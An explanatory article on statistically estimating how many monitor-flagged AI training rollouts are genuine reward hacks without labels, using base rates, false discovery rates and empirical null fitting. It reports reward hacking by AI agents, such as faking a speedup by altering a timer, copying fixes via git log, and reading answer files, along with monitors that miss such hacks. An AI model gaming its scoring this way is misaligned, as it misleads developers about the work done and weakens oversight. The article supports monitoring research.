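# Estimating how many flagged rollouts are true reward hacks without ground-truth labels

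## Why does the number of flags not tell you the number of reward hacks?

Developers train current AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring program or a second model grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning, actions and final answer. Many papers call it a trajectory, transcript or run. The grade is only a proxy for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists several such proxies, including user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code.

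A reward hack is a rollout that earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a clear case in MALT, its dataset of agent transcripts. The task was to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code, and a scoring script timed the result. The agent replaced the clock function with one that returned a thousandth of the real time, so the code would appear to run a thousand times faster than it did.

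Nobody can read every rollout, so developers use a monitor, a program that gives each rollout a score, where higher scores mean more suspicious. The monitor is often a language model with a prompt. In *RH-Detect*, a benchmark that pools eleven public datasets, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had six language models read transcripts and return a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. The user then picks a threshold, and any rollout whose score passes it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest work. Monitors can also miss hacks, as when one of METR's monitors gave the rollout with the slowed clock a score of 0.

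Some monitors are trained on labels, which are trusted verdicts on whether a rollout is a hack or honest. The monitor in *hacktrace* (2026) learned from labels supplied by hidden tests and a judge model. An unsupervised monitor uses no labelled examples. It might score a rollout by how unusual it looks beside the others, or by a language model's general knowledge of what cheating looks like. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses "unsupervised" more narrowly, for tools that bring odd behaviour to a person's attention and leave the verdict to that person. It counts a prompted judge as supervised because someone told the judge what to look for. For counting false flags, labels matter more than instructions, because a developer who has only a ranking and a set of flags needs labelled rollouts to measure how often the monitor errs.

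### Why labels are scarce

Reading transcripts takes time. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 paid annotators rated 300 conversations between AI agents, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each transcript. At that pace, one reader would need about 1,700 to 6,700 hours to read 10,000 rollouts. Careful labelling takes even longer. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark built from agents that operate computers, three annotators independently judged every trajectory that passed an initial filter, and more experienced reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours. Alibaba's Qwen Team says in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that expert review is faithful and hard to game, but rules it out for training because it cannot scale.

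A labeller also has to know what to look for, and the hacks keep changing. The Qwen Team kept a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching GitHub for the original fix to the bug in question. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read new rollouts and the team added any new shortcuts to the list. New hacks are easy to miss. Zhong and colleagues describe agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, that ran the command "git log" to copy the correct patch from the project's history. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit. Old labels don't cover new hacks, and using a monitor as a training signal makes the problem worse because, as *hacktrace* points out, the training changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect.

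Human raters also often disagree about labels. On the transcripts in *Inter-Agent Influence* that two people rated, the raters agreed on 68% of the simplest yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.27 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect). Annotators for *PreAct-Bench* (2026), who rated agent trajectories from 0 to 5, reached 0.469 on a similar coefficient. Neither study asked about reward hacks specifically, but there is little reason to think hacks are easier to label.

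Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which agents often tried to read the answers from a file, wrongly assuming that the task had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that it might not be cheating. METR also found that some hacks are visible only to a reviewer who knows the task and reads the code closely. Presuming that unflagged runs are honest takes less work, but it also produces errors. METR expects wrong labels on about 6% of the 8,229 MALT runs that it presumed benign without a manual review. If only 2% of rollouts are hacks, errors at that rate would outnumber the hacks by about three to one.

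### The arithmetic of 10,000 rollouts

Suppose a batch of 10,000 rollouts contains 200 reward hacks and 9,800 honest rollouts. At the chosen threshold, the monitor catches 80% of the hacks, which is 160, and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 3.5% of the honest rollouts, which is 343. (The 3.5% is realistic; Quan and colleagues measured the same false-positive rate for one of their better monitors.) Of the 503 flags in total, 160, or 32%, are real hacks. This fraction is the true share among flags, or precision in machine learning.

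By most standards the monitor in the example is good. It sorts 96% of all rollouts correctly. Yet two of every three flags land on honest work, because honest rollouts outnumber hacks 49 to 1, and a small error rate on a very large group produces more flags than a high success rate on a small one. *PreAct-Bench* writes the relation as a formula, which in words is:

true share = (hack rate × catch rate) ÷ (hack rate × catch rate + honest rate × false-positive rate)

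With the numbers above, the fraction of flagged rollouts that are hacks is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.0343), or 0.32. The same result follows from odds. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a rollout is a hack are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.035, or about 23, whatever the hack rate. That makes a flag strong evidence, but because hacks are rare, it raises the odds only to 23 to 49, which is again 32%.

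Now keep the monitor and its two error rates fixed and change only how common the hacks are.

| Hack rate | Hacks in 10,000 | Hacks caught | Honest rollouts flagged | All flags | True share among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 349 | 365 | 4% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 343 | 503 | 32% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 280 | 1,880 | 85% |

The number of hacks grows tenfold between the first two rows, but the number of flags grows by little more than a third. A batch with no hacks would still produce 350 flags.

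The spread in the table is realistic. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model, it found reward hacks in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, where the agent could see the scoring code. If the example's monitor had checked both sets of runs and made errors at the same rates, about 14% of its flags on HCAST and about 91% on RE-Bench would have been true reward hacks.

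The number of hacks can be calculated from the number of flags if the monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate are known. Subtracting the 350 flags that a wholly honest batch would produce from the 503, then dividing by the difference between the two rates (0.80 − 0.035), gives 200 hacks. But a developer without labels does not know those rates and cannot infer them from the flag count, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the monitor still catches 80% of hacks but has a false-positive rate of 1%, then 503 flags imply about 510 hacks in the batch, and 81% of the flags are real. If the false-positive rate is 5%, the same 503 flags imply about four hacks, and nearly every flag is false.

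People misjudge how many positive results are correct, with or without AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Ignoring the 1% is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel (1980).

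Test sets can hide the effect because researchers often fill them with the behaviour they want to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for its detector of failed agent runs, on a set in which 87% of the runs had failed. The paper's formula gives a precision of 0.25 at a failure rate of 5%, and 0.06 at 1%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector's precision at an attack rate of 2% was 0.117 when all the clean runs were ordinary ones and 0.039 when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A monitor's false-positive rate therefore depends on which honest rollouts it is run on, and a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold when the tasks change.

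### Three rates, and who needs the middle one

People regularly confuse three percentages in the example: the hack rate among all rollouts (2%), the share of flags that are true hacks (32%), and the share of hacks caught, also called recall (80%). The false-positive rate of 3.5% causes the worst confusion because it sounds like the chance that a flag is false, but that chance is 68%.

Reported figures may not distinguish the first two. *The Verification Horizon* defines "Hack Rate" as the percentage of rollouts that trigger the monitor. By that definition, the batch above has a hack rate of 5%, two and a half times the true rate. The Qwen Team's average hack rate across three coding benchmarks fell from 37.76% to 1.31% once it penalised flagged rollouts in training. If its monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest rollouts, those errors would account for less than one point of the first figure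 and about three quarters of the second. The actual error rate may be far smaller, since the monitor matches specific patterns. Still, the share of flags that are true hacks matters most when hacks have become rare, which is also when a developer would most want to announce the hack rate. Multiplying the number of flags by that share gives the number of hacks caught, 160 in the example. This is a minimum for the total number of hacks, because it excludes the 40 that the monitor missed.

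The same issue can affect an evaluator's headline result. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the time horizon is 11.3 hours if the attempts classified as cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Any honest run wrongly classified as cheating would reduce the lower estimate further.

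Someone who filters training data by deleting all 503 flagged rollouts removes 160 hacks and 343 honest rollouts, which may be acceptable. At a hack rate of 0.2%, they would delete about 22 honest rollouts for every hack. Using the flagged rollouts as examples of hacking to train the next monitor is riskier, because two thirds of the examples would be wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* explains that such errors do not average out like random noise, because the same rule picked both the true and the false cases, so the false ones share the features a new detector will learn from.

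The share of flags that are true hacks determines how many hacks reviewers can confirm in the time they have. METR's researchers wrote in 2025 that their methods for finding suspect runs had "a very high false-positive rate", so they used them only to choose which runs to read. They later estimated that they could manage a false-positive rate of around 5% for a typical evaluation, which would mean flagging 490 honest transcripts in a batch like the one above. At 10 to 40 minutes each, the example's 503 flags take 84 to 335 hours to read. A reviewer would read about three flags for each confirmed hack, or 23 if the hack rate were 0.2%.

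When a company monitors millions of rollouts, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce many false alerts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. A false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, applied to ten million trajectories, would produce 1,000 false alerts.

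All of these people could start with the same 10,000 monitor scores, a threshold, and 503 unlabeled flags. They can't get the true share from the number of flags. But counting flags discards much of the information in the scores, because it ignores how they are distributed. The question is whether anyone can recover the true share, 32%, from that distribution alone, and what they would have to assume about honest rollouts to do it.

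## How can the scores alone reveal the share of false flags?

If the developer knows that the monitor's false-positive rate is 3.5%, they can estimate how many of the 503 flags in the earlier example are hacks. A batch of 10,000 honest rollouts would produce about 350 false flags, which leaves about 153 hacks, or 30% of the flags. This estimate is slightly too low because 200 of the rollouts are hacks, which can't produce false flags. The 9,800 honest rollouts should produce about 343 false flags, which leaves about 160 hacks, or 32%.

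This calculation doesn't require the monitor's catch rate, which matters only for counting the hacks the monitor missed. Efron (2007), in *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates*, applies the same calculation to genes. He expected 2.71 ordinary genes to pass his cutoff by chance, and 28 genes passed in total, so about a tenth of the 28 are probably false discoveries.

As before, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the answer a lot. Chance variation matters less because, if the rollouts are independent, the number of false flags in a batch this size typically varies by about 18 in either direction, which moves the share by less than four points. For now, we assume the developer knows exactly how honest rollouts score.

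### The two-groups model

A count at one threshold ignores how far past it each rollout scored. To use that information, statisticians treat the histogram of all the scores as two histograms added together. A share p0 of the rollouts are honest, and their scores follow the null distribution f0. The remaining share, p1 = 1 − p0, are hacks, and their scores follow another distribution, f1. The overall distribution is

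f(z) = p0 f0(z) + p1 f1(z)

where f(z) is the density at score z, meaning the height of the smoothed histogram there. This is the two-groups model. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, calls it too simple to have a single identifiable author. The developer can observe f but not the two parts.

Converting the scores to z-values helps because null cases should then follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A rollout that scores higher than 97.5% of honest rollouts gets a z-value of 1.96. The example's threshold becomes 1.81, since 3.5% of a standard normal lies above that point. Suppose the hacks follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2.65, which puts 80% of them past the threshold.

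Now consider only the rollouts that score very close to some value z. Honest rollouts contribute p0 f0(z) to the height of the histogram there, out of a total height of f(z). By Bayes' rule, the probability that one of these rollouts is honest is

local fdr(z) = p0 f0(z) ÷ f(z)

This is the local false discovery rate. The tail false discovery rate asks the same question about every rollout at or above z, so it uses areas instead of heights. If F0(z) is the fraction of honest rollouts that score at least z, and F(z) is the fraction of all rollouts that do, then

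tail Fdr(z) = p0 F0(z) ÷ F(z)

At the threshold this is 0.98 × 0.035 ÷ 0.0503, or 0.68, and one minus it is the true share of 32%.

The tail Fdr is the average of the local fdr over the flagged rollouts, because summing p0 f0 over all scores past the threshold gives p0 F0, and dividing that by F gives the tail Fdr. The local fdr normally falls as scores rise, so at the threshold it is higher than the tail Fdr. In the example, a rollout that scores exactly 1.81 is 93% likely to be honest, compared with 68% for the average flagged rollout.

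| z-value | Flags | Honest | Hacks | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 to 2.0 | 131 | 120 | 11 | 92% |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 199 | 162 | 37 | 81% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 87 | 48 | 39 | 55% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 44 | 11 | 33 | 25% |
| Above 3.5 | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| All flags | 503 | 343 | 160 | 68% |

The local fdr also gives the number of hacks. Each flag counts as one minus its local fdr, so a flag with a local fdr of 0.92 counts as 0.08 of a hack, and one with 0.05 counts as 0.95. Adding these up over all 503 flags gives 160 hacks.

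Rollouts with the same score get the same local fdr, even if the developer has other reasons to suspect one of them. Efron gives a correction that takes such reasons into account. Suppose 90% of all cases are null, and the score alone gives one case a local fdr of 0.40. If that case had only a 50% chance of being null before anyone saw its score, its probability of being null falls to 0.069. A similar adjustment might be appropriate for a rollout from a task where the agent could see the scoring code.

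### Estimating f from the scores

Even when p0 and f0 are known, we still need f, which we can estimate from all the scores in the batch. The simplest estimate is a histogram, but its bars are unreliable at high scores, where there are few rollouts. Efron's program locfdr therefore fits a smooth curve to the histogram. It counts the rollouts in narrow score bins, then runs a Poisson regression, which treats each count as random and finds the curve that makes the observed counts most likely. In the basic version, the logarithm of the expected count is a seventh-degree polynomial in the score. A second-degree polynomial would force the curve to be a normal distribution, and the extra terms let it follow a bulge of hacks in the tail.

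Smoothing can noticeably change the estimated local fdr. One bin in Efron's gene data held 17 genes, of which he expected 2.68 to be null. Those counts give a local fdr of 0.16, while the smooth curve gave 0.24.

The estimates are quite precise when the null distribution is known. Efron simulated batches of 1,500 independent cases. At a z-value of 3, where the true local fdr was 0.12, the typical error was about 0.01. He recommends at least several hundred cases, so a batch of 10,000 rollouts is more than enough.

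The method makes no assumption about the shape of f1, because the observed total already includes the hacks. Honest rollouts can also follow different distributions as long as f0 is right on average, so a batch can mix easy and hard tasks. But if honest rollouts on one task tend to look suspicious, flags on that task are false more often than you would expect from their scores, even when the estimate for the whole batch is correct.

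### Estimating the share of honest rollouts

The simplest choice for p0 is 1, which treats every rollout as honest. This makes the monitor look slightly worse than it is, giving 350 expected false flags instead of 343 in the earlier example. The difference is negligible when hacks are rare, but if 20% of rollouts were hacks, setting p0 to 1 would lower the estimated true share from 85% to 81%.

A better estimate uses p-values. The p-value of a rollout is the fraction of honest rollouts that score at least as high, so a small p-value is suspicious. By definition, a tenth of honest rollouts have p-values below 0.1, another tenth fall between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Their histogram is flat. The hacks pile up near 0, so nearly all the rollouts at the other end are honest, and the height of the flat part shows how many honest rollouts there are in total. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to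 false discovery rates*, picks a cutoff λ and calculates

estimated p0 = (number of p-values above λ) ÷ ((1 − λ) × number of rollouts)

With λ = 0.5, the example has about 4,901 p-values above the cutoff, from 4,900 honest rollouts and one hack. If all 10,000 rollouts were honest, there would be 5,000. The estimated honest share is therefore 4,901 ÷ 5,000, or 0.98, and multiplying it by 10,000 × 0.035 gives 343 expected false flags. This recovers the 32% share of false flags without any labels, but the developer must know the null distribution.

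Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, used the same cutoff on 3,170 genes from two types of breast tumour and estimated that 67% were null. The estimate tends to be too high because any non-null case with a large p-value counts as null. They call it conservative because this overstates the number of false discoveries.

Raising λ excludes more hacks but leaves fewer rollouts to count. In the example, chance typically moves the estimate of p0 by about 0.01 when λ is 0.5 and by 0.02 when λ is 0.8. The method dates to Schweder and Spjøtvoll (1982), according to *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023). Statisticians still disagree about how to choose λ. Gao and Roquain (2026) call 0.5 a common default in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*. Their method computes the estimate for every λ, takes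 the smallest, and multiplies it by a correction factor, since the smallest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too low.

An error of 0.01 in p0 changes the expected number of false flags by only three or four, but it changes the estimated number of hacks in the whole batch by 100, half the true total of 200. The scores can therefore be used to estimate the share of hacks among flags much more accurately than the overall hack rate.

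### Setting a limit on false flags

A developer who hasn't chosen a threshold can turn the problem round, and ask which threshold would keep the share of false flags below, say, 10%. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard answer in 1995. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest, and call the kth smallest p(k). For a limit q, find the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k × q ÷ N

and flag the k rollouts with the smallest p-values. If every rollout were honest, about N × p(k) of them would have p-values as small as p(k). The rule compares that number with k, the number of flags, and picks the most lenient threshold at which the ratio is at most q. As Storey shows, this is the same as estimating the tail Fdr with p0 set to 1 and lowering the threshold until the estimate reaches the limit.

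With a 10% limit on the share of false flags, the rule would raise the example's threshold from 1.81 to about 3.23. About 63 flags would remain, six of them false. The higher threshold would miss 143 of the 200 hacks, compared with 40 at the original threshold. To keep all 503 flags, the developer would have to accept a limit of about 70%.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that when the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate stays at or below q. The rate is about p0 × q, so dividing q by an estimate of p0 allows a few more flags. The guarantee applies to the average over many batches, and the false discovery proportion in any one batch can be higher than q. Storey warns that treating it as a guaranteed upper bound gives "a false sense of security".

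*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a separate set of cases known to be ordinary to derive upper limits on the proportion of false flags in the actual batch. These limits hold at all thresholds at once. For a developer who already has 503 flags, such a bound or a direct estimate is more useful than a rule that would choose different rollouts to flag.

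### The flags closest to the threshold

A limit on the average can still allow weak flags at the end of the list. In the example, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a 10% limit admits a last rollout that is 24% likely to be honest. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, repeated the simulations from the 1995 paper and found settings where the rule kept the false discovery rate below 5% but the last discovery was false more than 30% of the time. This happens because each obvious hack increases k, which raises the limit on p(k) and lets in weaker cases.

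The boundary false discovery rate is the probability that the case with the largest p-value on the list is a false discovery. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2024) shows how far this can be from the average, using published experiments on "nudges", small changes in how people are offered a choice. With a 10% limit, the rule accepted 202 results. The estimated share of false results was 0.6% among the strongest 115, 22% among the other 87, and about 32% in a narrow band at the edge of the list.

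Soloff and colleagues propose a different rule, the support line procedure, which picks the k that maximises

k × q ÷ N − p(k)

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule continues to the last k at which this quantity is at least zero. The support line procedure stops where the quantity peaks, because beyond that point the increase in p-values outweighs the increase in the number of flags. If the p-values are independent and those of honest rollouts are evenly spread, the boundary false discovery rate is exactly p0 × q. With q at 20%, the support line procedure would keep about 55 of the example's flags, four or five of them false. These are roughly the rollouts with a local fdr below 0.20, the cutoff Efron uses for reporting genes, though he admits it is subjective.

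The right cutoff depends on how much harm a false lead does relative to the benefit of a true one. If that ratio is ω, Soloff and colleagues show that a case is worth pursuing only if its local fdr is at most 1 ÷ (1 + ω). Suppose a reviewer will read up to four honest rollouts to find one hack. Then ω is 1/4 and the cutoff is 0.80. In the example, the local fdr falls to 0.80 at a z-value of about 2.27. The 243 flags above that point contain 130 hacks, and the other 260 contain only 30. A reviewer who went by the average over all 503 flags, about two honest rollouts per hack, would have read everything.

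Correlated scores can break the support line guarantee. In *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, Mostow and Xiang (2026) combined the procedure with Storey's estimate of p0 and found more true discoveries in simulations. But when the test statistics were strongly and positively correlated, the combined procedure exceeded its limit with λ = 0.5, though it performed well with λ = 0.2.

In *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present Domino, a stricter procedure whose guarantee holds however the cases are correlated. They tested it on 1,345 genes that biologists had already classified as essential or non-essential for cell survival, using 100 random splits of the data. With limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the last gene the Benjamini–Hochberg rule selected was a false discovery in 46%, 59% and 66% of runs, respectively, even though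 92% to 96% of all the genes it selected were essential. Domino's last gene was false in only 4% to 6% of runs, but it found 86% to 88% of the essential genes, compared with 94% to 96% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Zhang and colleagues could calculate p-values because they had a set of non-essential genes from which to learn how null cases score. A developer with only unlabelled rollouts has no comparable set of known honest rollouts. *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (Xiang, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the null distribution is symmetric about zero. If honest scores were symmetric in this way and hacks rarely scored low, the developer could estimate the number of honest rollouts near +2 by counting the rollouts near −2.

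## How is a null distribution fitted to unlabelled scores?

Converting monitor scores to z-values requires knowing what fraction of honest rollouts score above each value, and a developer without labels doesn't know that. One way out is an empirical null, a null distribution fitted to the central bulk of the observed scores, where nearly every rollout is presumably honest. (Another is to measure the null on separate rollouts known to be honest.)

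### Why monitor scores have no theoretical null

A geneticist who compares a gene's activity in healthy and sick patients can calculate a t-statistic, the difference between the two group averages divided by its estimated standard error. If the gene's activity is distributed the same way in both groups, probability theory gives the statistic's distribution, called a theoretical null, before anyone collects data.

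Unlike a test statistic, a monitor score has no theoretical null distribution. When a language model gives a rollout 40 out of 100 for suspicion, the fraction of honest rollouts that would receive 40 or more depends on the prompt, the monitoring model and the tasks.

Even real test statistics often depart from their theoretical null. Efron compared the mathematics pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students at 3,748 California high schools. In theory, the test statistics of ordinary schools should have had a standard deviation of 1, but that of the histogram's central peak was 1.52.

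Efron gives several reasons for such mismatches. The mathematical assumptions may fail, for instance because the measurements aren't normally distributed. Statisticians can often correct for that by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the statistics each time (permutation). Shuffling doesn't reveal the other causes. Unobserved covariates, such as patients' age or general health, affect some genes more than others and widen the null. Correlation among the measurements behind each statistic can make the statistic more or less variable than its formula implies. Correlation between the statistics can also change the width of the null for a whole batch, even when the theory is right for each statistic on its own.

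If a monitor returns only one number per rollout, the developer has no group labels to shuffle to build a permutation null. Covariates such as the task also cause problems, because honest work on one task can look more suspicious than honest work on another. Efron simulated a similar situation by adding a small random shift to each null case, which raised the null's standard deviation from 1 to 1.12. Using the theoretical null then produced far too many discoveries, while using an empirical null, with an average standard deviation of 1.14, gave nearly correct false discovery rates.

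### Fitting a bell curve to the centre

Fitting the null distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores overestimates the number of false flags, because the hacks distort both values. In the running example, the 10,000 scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.07, while the honest ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A normal curve fitted to all the scores predicts about 486 false flags instead of 343, so only 17 of the 503 flags would appear to be hacks.

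Efron's methods fit the null distribution to the scores near the peak, under the zero assumption that nearly all of these scores come from null cases. They model the null as a normal distribution with unknown mean δ0 and standard deviation σ0. The fit gives δ0, σ0 and the null share p0, and the developer extends the fitted curve into the tail to estimate the number of false flags.

**Central matching** relies on the fact that the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola. It starts from locfdr's smooth curve f. Near the peak, f should be almost equal to p0 f0, so

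log f(z) ≈ β0 + β1 z + β2 z²

The program finds the three coefficients by least squares, using only a few histogram bins around the peak. It then solves for the null:

- σ0² = −1 ÷ (2β2), because a wider curve has a flatter top
- δ0 = β1 σ0²
- log p0 = β0 + ½ (δ0² ÷ σ0² + log 2πσ0²)

If the example's histogram had no random noise, a fit between −0.5 and 0.5 would give a mean of 0.002, a width of 1.002 and an honest share of 0.983. The developer would then expect 349 false flags and estimate that 31% of flagged rollouts are real hacks, close to the true 32%.

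**Truncated maximum likelihood** uses the scores inside an interval from −x0 to x0 and assumes that no non-null case falls there. Let N0 be the number of scores inside, out of N in total, and let H0 be the probability that a null score falls inside. The probability that any score falls inside is then θ = p0 H0, and the likelihood is

θ^N0 (1 − θ)^(N − N0) × the product of φ(zi) ÷ H0 over the scores inside

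where φ is the normal density with mean δ0 and width σ0. The product depends on how the scores are arranged within the interval, which determines the mean and width. The other factor depends only on how many scores are inside, and once H0 is known it gives p0 as θ ÷ H0.

Efron used x0 = 2 in his simulations. In the running example, the interval ±2 contains about 52 hacks, which raise the fitted width to 1.01 and the honest share to 0.988. The method would then predict 367 false flags, implying that 27% of the flags are real. Shrinking the interval to ±1 would leave only about ten hacks inside. But the typical error in the width would rise from about 0.01 to 0.04, enough to move the estimated share by more than ten points.

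According to Efron, maximum likelihood is generally more stable than central matching but depends strongly on the chosen interval. Central matching adjusts automatically when the null is far from standard normal, but its estimate of the mean can vary a lot. locfdr uses maximum likelihood by default but reports both estimates. *locfdr example*, a guide to the program, also lists a "split normal" version of central matching that allows different widths on the two sides of the peak, which could help if the scores of honest rollouts are skewed.

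A developer can partly check a fit without labels by converting the scores into p-values under the fitted null. If the fit is good, the histogram of p-values should be flat apart from a pile-up of small values. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) shows this for a gene dataset, where a fitted null of width 1.33 gave a much flatter histogram than the theoretical null did. But most of the p-values come from the bulk of the scores, so the check is only weak evidence that the fitted null is right in the tail, where the flags are.

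### Other ways to fit the null

If many non-null cases score near the centre, Efron's estimates are biased, and a larger batch doesn't remove the bias. Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, use Fourier analysis, which describes the distribution of scores as a combination of waves. They calculate

φn(t) = (1/n) × the sum of e^(itXj) over all n scores Xj

where a larger t means a higher frequency. Null cases share one mean and one width, so they contribute p0 e^(iδ0t − σ0²t²/2). If the non-null cases are spread smoothly over many values, or have larger widths, their contributions fade faster as t increases. At a high enough frequency almost only the null is left. The rate at which the size of φn shrinks gives the width, and the rate at which its phase turns gives the mean. If t is too high, random noise swamps both.

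Jin and Cai compared the methods in a simulation with 10% non-null cases and a true null width of 0.71. Efron's estimate of the width was typically off by 0.030 with 10,000 cases and 0.029 with 640,000, while the Fourier estimate's error fell from 0.009 to 0.002 over the same range. The Fourier method's advantage depends on how the non-null scores are distributed, though. In the running example, all hacks come from a single bell curve as wide as the honest one, so their relative contribution doesn't shrink at higher frequencies.

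Cai and Jin (2010), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Estimating the Null Density*, proved that a version of this method is as accurate as possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor. If the non-null share stays fixed, the worst-case error still shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the batch size, and going from 10,000 cases to 100,000 raises that logarithm by just 25%. Errors fell much faster in their simulations. The Fourier method did better than Efron's under weak to moderate correlation and worse under strong correlation.

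*A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation* (Strimmer, 2008) combines truncated maximum likelihood with a different way of estimating f, which assumes only that small p-values are at least as common as larger ones. Strimmer's program, fdrtool, also chooses the interval automatically. It first fits a rough null, then picks the cutoff that leaves the smallest share of non-null cases inside the interval (Klaus and Strimmer, 2024, *Estimation of (Local) False Discovery Rates and Higher Criticism*). For z-values, it fixes the null's mean at zero and estimates only the width, so a developer would have to centre the monitor scores first.

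Many monitor scores don't follow a bell curve. They may be whole numbers from 0 to 100, with most rollouts near 0. Schwartzman's *Empirical Null and False Discovery Rate Inference for Exponential Families* (2008) extends central matching to a large class of distributions, including some for non-negative scores and some for whole numbers. His method, "mode matching", fits a Poisson regression to the histogram counts around the peak, without first fitting a smooth curve to the whole histogram. In simulations, the choice of interval around the peak mattered more than bin width. He also found that estimated false discovery rates tend to be too low in the far tail, where scores are sparse. The developer still has to choose the family of distributions, and there is no theory of monitor scores to identify the right one.

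*Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the null distribution is normal. It estimates a series of corrections to the normal curve, called Hermite coefficients, from the scores, and reconstructs the tail in a separate step.

A developer could average several methods instead of choosing one. *fdrSAFE* (Landy and Parmigiani, 2024) does this with locfdr, fdrtool and a third program, qvalue. Because qvalue takes p-values, it needs a null from elsewhere. *fdrSAFE* fits a simple mixture to the observed scores and uses it to generate ten artificial batches in which the right answers are known. It runs up to 292 combinations of program and settings on those batches, then applies the ten most accurate to the real scores and averages their results.

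No single program was best in all three simulations, but fdrSAFE matched or came close to the best in each. On 5,370 genes from an experiment in which researchers had set the true differences, fdrSAFE had the smallest error in tail false discovery rates, and locfdr had a slightly larger error. However, qvalue was more accurate for lists with an estimated false discovery rate of 5% or less.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the methods share. The artificial batches in fdrSAFE always have a normal null centred at zero. Two of the three simulations also used such a null, so they tested only whether fdrSAFE tolerates unexpected non-null scores. If the scores of honest rollouts have a long upper tail, fdrSAFE would choose its methods using batches whose null lacks that tail.

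### The cost in precision

Efron reported in 2008 that using an empirical null makes the estimates much less precise. In his simulated batches of 1,500 cases, 10% of them non-null, fitting the null instead of knowing it made the standard errors two to three times as large near a local fdr of 0.20. An estimate of 0.20 ± 0.02 became about 0.20 ± 0.05. Nearly all of the extra error came from estimating the null's mean and width, and knowing p0 and f exactly would have reduced it by less than 1%.

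The share of false flags is a tail Fdr, whose error increases more. At a z-value of 2.5 in the same simulation, the typical error rose from 5% to 23% of the tail Fdr's value.

The fits were also slightly biased. The true p0 was 0.90, but central matching estimated it at 0.924 on average and maximum likelihood at 0.933, because both methods count non-null cases near the centre as null. They therefore missed between a quarter and a third of the non-null cases. The average fitted widths, 1.02 and 1.035, were also too large.

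Random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. With 10,000 independent rollouts and an interval of ±2, the fitted mean and width in the running example would each typically be off by about 0.01. Together, these errors would move the estimated share of real hacks by about four percentage points, so a batch of that size is large enough for a useful estimate if the assumptions hold.

*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) proves that in some settings, any procedure that has to learn the null from the scores either can have a substantial false discovery rate or may make no discoveries where a procedure that knew the null would make many.

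### How much the width matters

Suppose honest scores are standard normal, but the fitted width is wrong. The threshold stays at 1.81, the monitor still flags 503 rollouts, and the honest share stays at 0.98. The last column of the table shows the results for a stricter threshold of 3, which about 86 rollouts exceed.

| Fitted width | Expected false flags | Implied hacks among 503 flags | Implied true share | Implied true share above 3 |
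|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 216 | 287 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 277 | 226 | 45% | 91% |
| 1.00 (correct) | 343 | 160 | 32% | 85% |
| 1.05 | 414 | 89 | 18% | 76% |
| 1.10 | 488 | 15 | 3% | 64% |

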